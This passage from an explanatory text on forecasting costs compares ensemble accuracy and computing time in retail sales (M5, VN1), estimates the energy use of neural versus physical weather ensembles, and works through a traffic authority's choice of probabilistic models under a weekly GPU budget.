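The design of the tests limits how far these rankings generalize. The airline test has 12 outcomes, so a coverage of 92% means 11 hits and one miss. The Belgian test has 330 outcomes, but they come from a single month in neighbouring provinces, so one unexpected turn in the epidemic could put most of them outside the intervals at once. Default settings and a fixed number of passes through the data (30 for traffic) may also have left the normalizing flow undertrained. DeepAR beat the bootstrap on COVID-19 cases but clearly lost to it on traffic. Besher and colleagues treat the results as illustrative. The largest differences in computing time are more likely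 to recur because they come from the number of network runs, although the software also affects them.

### The price of averaging several models

In *The cost of ensembling*, Zanotti (2025) measured what an ensemble of different models adds in retail, using 28,298 daily sales series from the M5 competition and 15,053 weekly ones from VN1, a 2024 competition. Zanotti trained each model on all the series of a dataset at once, obtained quantiles by conformal prediction, and averaged them across models. Some ensembles combined the models with the best point forecasts, and others combined the fastest models. The loss below is the pinball loss averaged over 13 quantile levels.

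| Data | Forecast | Loss | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| M5 | XGBoost | 0.258 | 4.3 hours |
| M5 | LightGBM, the best single model | 0.256 | 12.3 hours |
| M5 | Two most accurate (XGBoost, LightGBM) | 0.255 | 16.6 hours |
| M5 | Two fastest (CatBoost, linear regression) | 0.230 | 6.1 hours |
| M5 | Four fastest | 0.218 | 15.2 hours |
| VN1 | XGBoost, the best single model | 2.469 | 9 minutes |
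| VN1 | Two most accurate | 2.369 | 37 minutes |
| VN1 | Four most accurate | 2.386 | 7.9 hours |
| VN1 | Five fastest | 2.339 | 61 minutes |

On M5, averaging the two fastest models improved on LightGBM by 10% in half the time, although each model alone was worse than LightGBM. Averaging XGBoost with LightGBM gave almost no improvement. Both build their forecasts from long sequences of small decision trees, so they probably make similar errors. On VN1, adding a random forest to the three most accurate models raised the computing time from 58 minutes to 7.9 hours and improved the loss by 1%.

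On the M5 point forecasts, XGBoost alone had the lowest error (0.755 on a scaled measure), and the best ensemble had 0.757. Ensembles did improve the M5 quantile forecasts, but Zanotti's conclusion that they consistently improve forecasts is too strong for the point forecasts.

In many cases, retraining less often saved more computing time than choosing a smaller ensemble. On M5, going from weekly to fortnightly retraining cut computing time by about a third. With no retraining for a year, the fast ensembles' point forecasts were less than 2% worse on M5 and less than 5% worse on VN1. Quantile forecasts deteriorated more steadily on M5, while on VN1 they were best with retraining every four weeks. Zanotti suggests monthly retraining as a compromise. However, demand was fairly stable in both datasets, and a model not retrained since a pandemic or a price shock could do much worse.

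The study also estimates that a large retailer would pay about $2.25 million for an average M5 ensemble with the most frequent retraining, and about $500,000 with none. The average ensemble ran for 18 hours, which costs about $64 at the assumed $3.50 an hour. The study scales this up to the retailer's billion series (200,000 products in 5,000 stores), assuming that cost grows in proportion to the number of series.

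### Time and energy for weather ensembles

ECMWF states that its neural ensemble, AIFS ENS, is more than 10 times faster than its physical forecasting system and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Outsiders cannot check the energy figure against measurements. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, found that no operational weather system has published measurements of its forecasts' energy use, so they estimated it from run times and hardware.

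ECMWF's figure can be reconstructed in a similar way. Colfescu and colleagues list a 15-day run of the physical model as taking 46 minutes on 64 computing nodes. If that is for one member, 51 members take about 2,500 node-hours, or 1,250 kWh if each node draws half a kilowatt. According to ECMWF's user guide, AIFS ENS needs a single GPU for less than a minute. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) uses 1.2 kW for a GPU and its share of the node on a recent Swiss supercomputer. At that rate, and if the GPU time is also for one member, 51 members take at most 1 kWh. The physical model would then use about 1,200 times as much energy, so ECMWF's figure is plausible for the forecast itself.

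Including training changes this comparison little. ECMWF trained the current version for about a week on 32 GPUs, or roughly 6,500 kWh at the same rate. The physical ensemble uses that much in five runs, or less than three days. If ECMWF also trained 20 trial versions, the total would equal what the ensemble uses in about seven weeks.

The computing needed for training varies widely between networks. FourCastNet 3, a neural ensemble from NVIDIA, took about 90,000 GPU-hours to train according to *A Station-Based Evaluation of Machine Learning-based Weather Forecasting Models in Northern Norway* (2026), about 17 times as many as AIFS ENS. Pangu-Weather uses less energy per forecast than GraphCast, another deterministic network, but training it took 62,000 kWh, compared with 2,900 kWh for GraphCast. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that Pangu-Weather would have to make more than 80 million forecasts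 to make up the difference. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, with training included, neural models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physical model.

*Stochastically Perturbed Weights* creates ensemble members by randomly changing the weights of an existing deterministic network, so it requires no additional training. When applied to the deterministic version of AIFS, it uses the same amount of compute per member as AIFS ENS.

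The type of generator also affects how much computation a forecast needs. GenCast takes about 8 minutes per 15-day member on one chip because, as Lang and Magnusson explain, a diffusion model runs its network many times per step, whereas AIFS ENS runs its network once. Colfescu and colleagues' estimate for GenCast works out at 0.9 kWh for 50 members over 15 days, slightly below the 1 kWh above, but it covers only the chip and excludes the host computer, networking and cooling.

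Part of the advantage over physical models comes from the coarser grid, which has a spacing of 31 km instead of 9 km. If halving the spacing takes eight times the computing, a physical ensemble at 31 km would need about 1/41 as much as one at 9 km, and the factor of 1,000 would shrink to about 25. The larger factor is fairer for pressure or winds high in the atmosphere, where AIFS ENS already outperforms the 9 km ensemble. For rain in the mountains, the neural forecast lacks detail that the physical ensemble uses some of its extra energy to produce. The factor also depends heavily on the network and the physical system it replaces. *FourCastNet* (2022), which describes an early deterministic network, estimated a factor of about 12,000 even with both systems at a spacing of 18 km.

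AIFS ENS also starts from ECMWF's physical data assimilation, and the factor of 1,000 applies only to the forecasts that follow. If assimilation takes a fifth of the energy of a physical forecasting system, replacing all the forecasts with neural ones reduces the total by a factor of about five. ECMWF still runs both ensembles, so for now the neural one adds to its energy use. *Diffusion-LAM* (2025) points out that a centre may also use the savings to run more members. The centre's energy use would then fall by less, or not at all.

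### A choice under a fixed budget

A traffic authority wants a new 24-hour forecast every hour for the 963 sensors in the experiment, and it has one hour of GPU time a week. It retrains weekly, so each training run is used for 168 forecasts.

| Model | Training | 168 forecasts | Total for the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 121 s | 33 s | 3 minutes |
| Quantile network | 170 s | 57 s | 4 minutes |
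| TimeGrad | 285 s | 2,737 s | 50 minutes |
| Normalizing flow | 391 s | 4,500 s | 82 minutes |
| Chronos-2 | 5 s | 111,120 s | 31 hours |

The flow and Chronos-2 require too much computation. If the authority only needs a separate warning level for each sensor and hour, the quantile network is the obvious candidate. It has the best CRPS in the experiment and leaves 56 minutes to spare. Running ten such networks would take 38 minutes, and the benchmark by Borchert and colleagues suggests that combining them would help, but with diminishing returns. They built ensembles under limits on forecasting time per series, and the average accuracy rank (lower is better) improved from 13.8 at 1 millisecond to 8.3 at 10 milliseconds and 5.6 at 100 milliseconds.

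To estimate the probability that a jam lasts more than three hours, the authority needs whole paths. TimeGrad fits the budget, and its CRPS was 43% lower than DeepAR's. The authority could also train a second TimeGrad network from different random weights and draw 50 of the 100 paths from it. The forecast would then include some uncertainty about the model, and because the number of paths stays the same, the weekly total would rise only from 50 to 55 minutes. Another option, which takes much less computing, is to draw values from the quantile network and link the hours with a Gaussian copula, as Choi and colleagues did, but the copula may get the dependence between hours wrong.

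The experiment's scores come from a single day of traffic, so the authority should test the candidates on more days before choosing one. Training TimeGrad once on older data and forecasting 30 later days takes about 13 minutes, and doing the same with the quantile network takes only 3. For each of those days, the authority can compare the length of the longest jam in the simulated paths with that of the real one.
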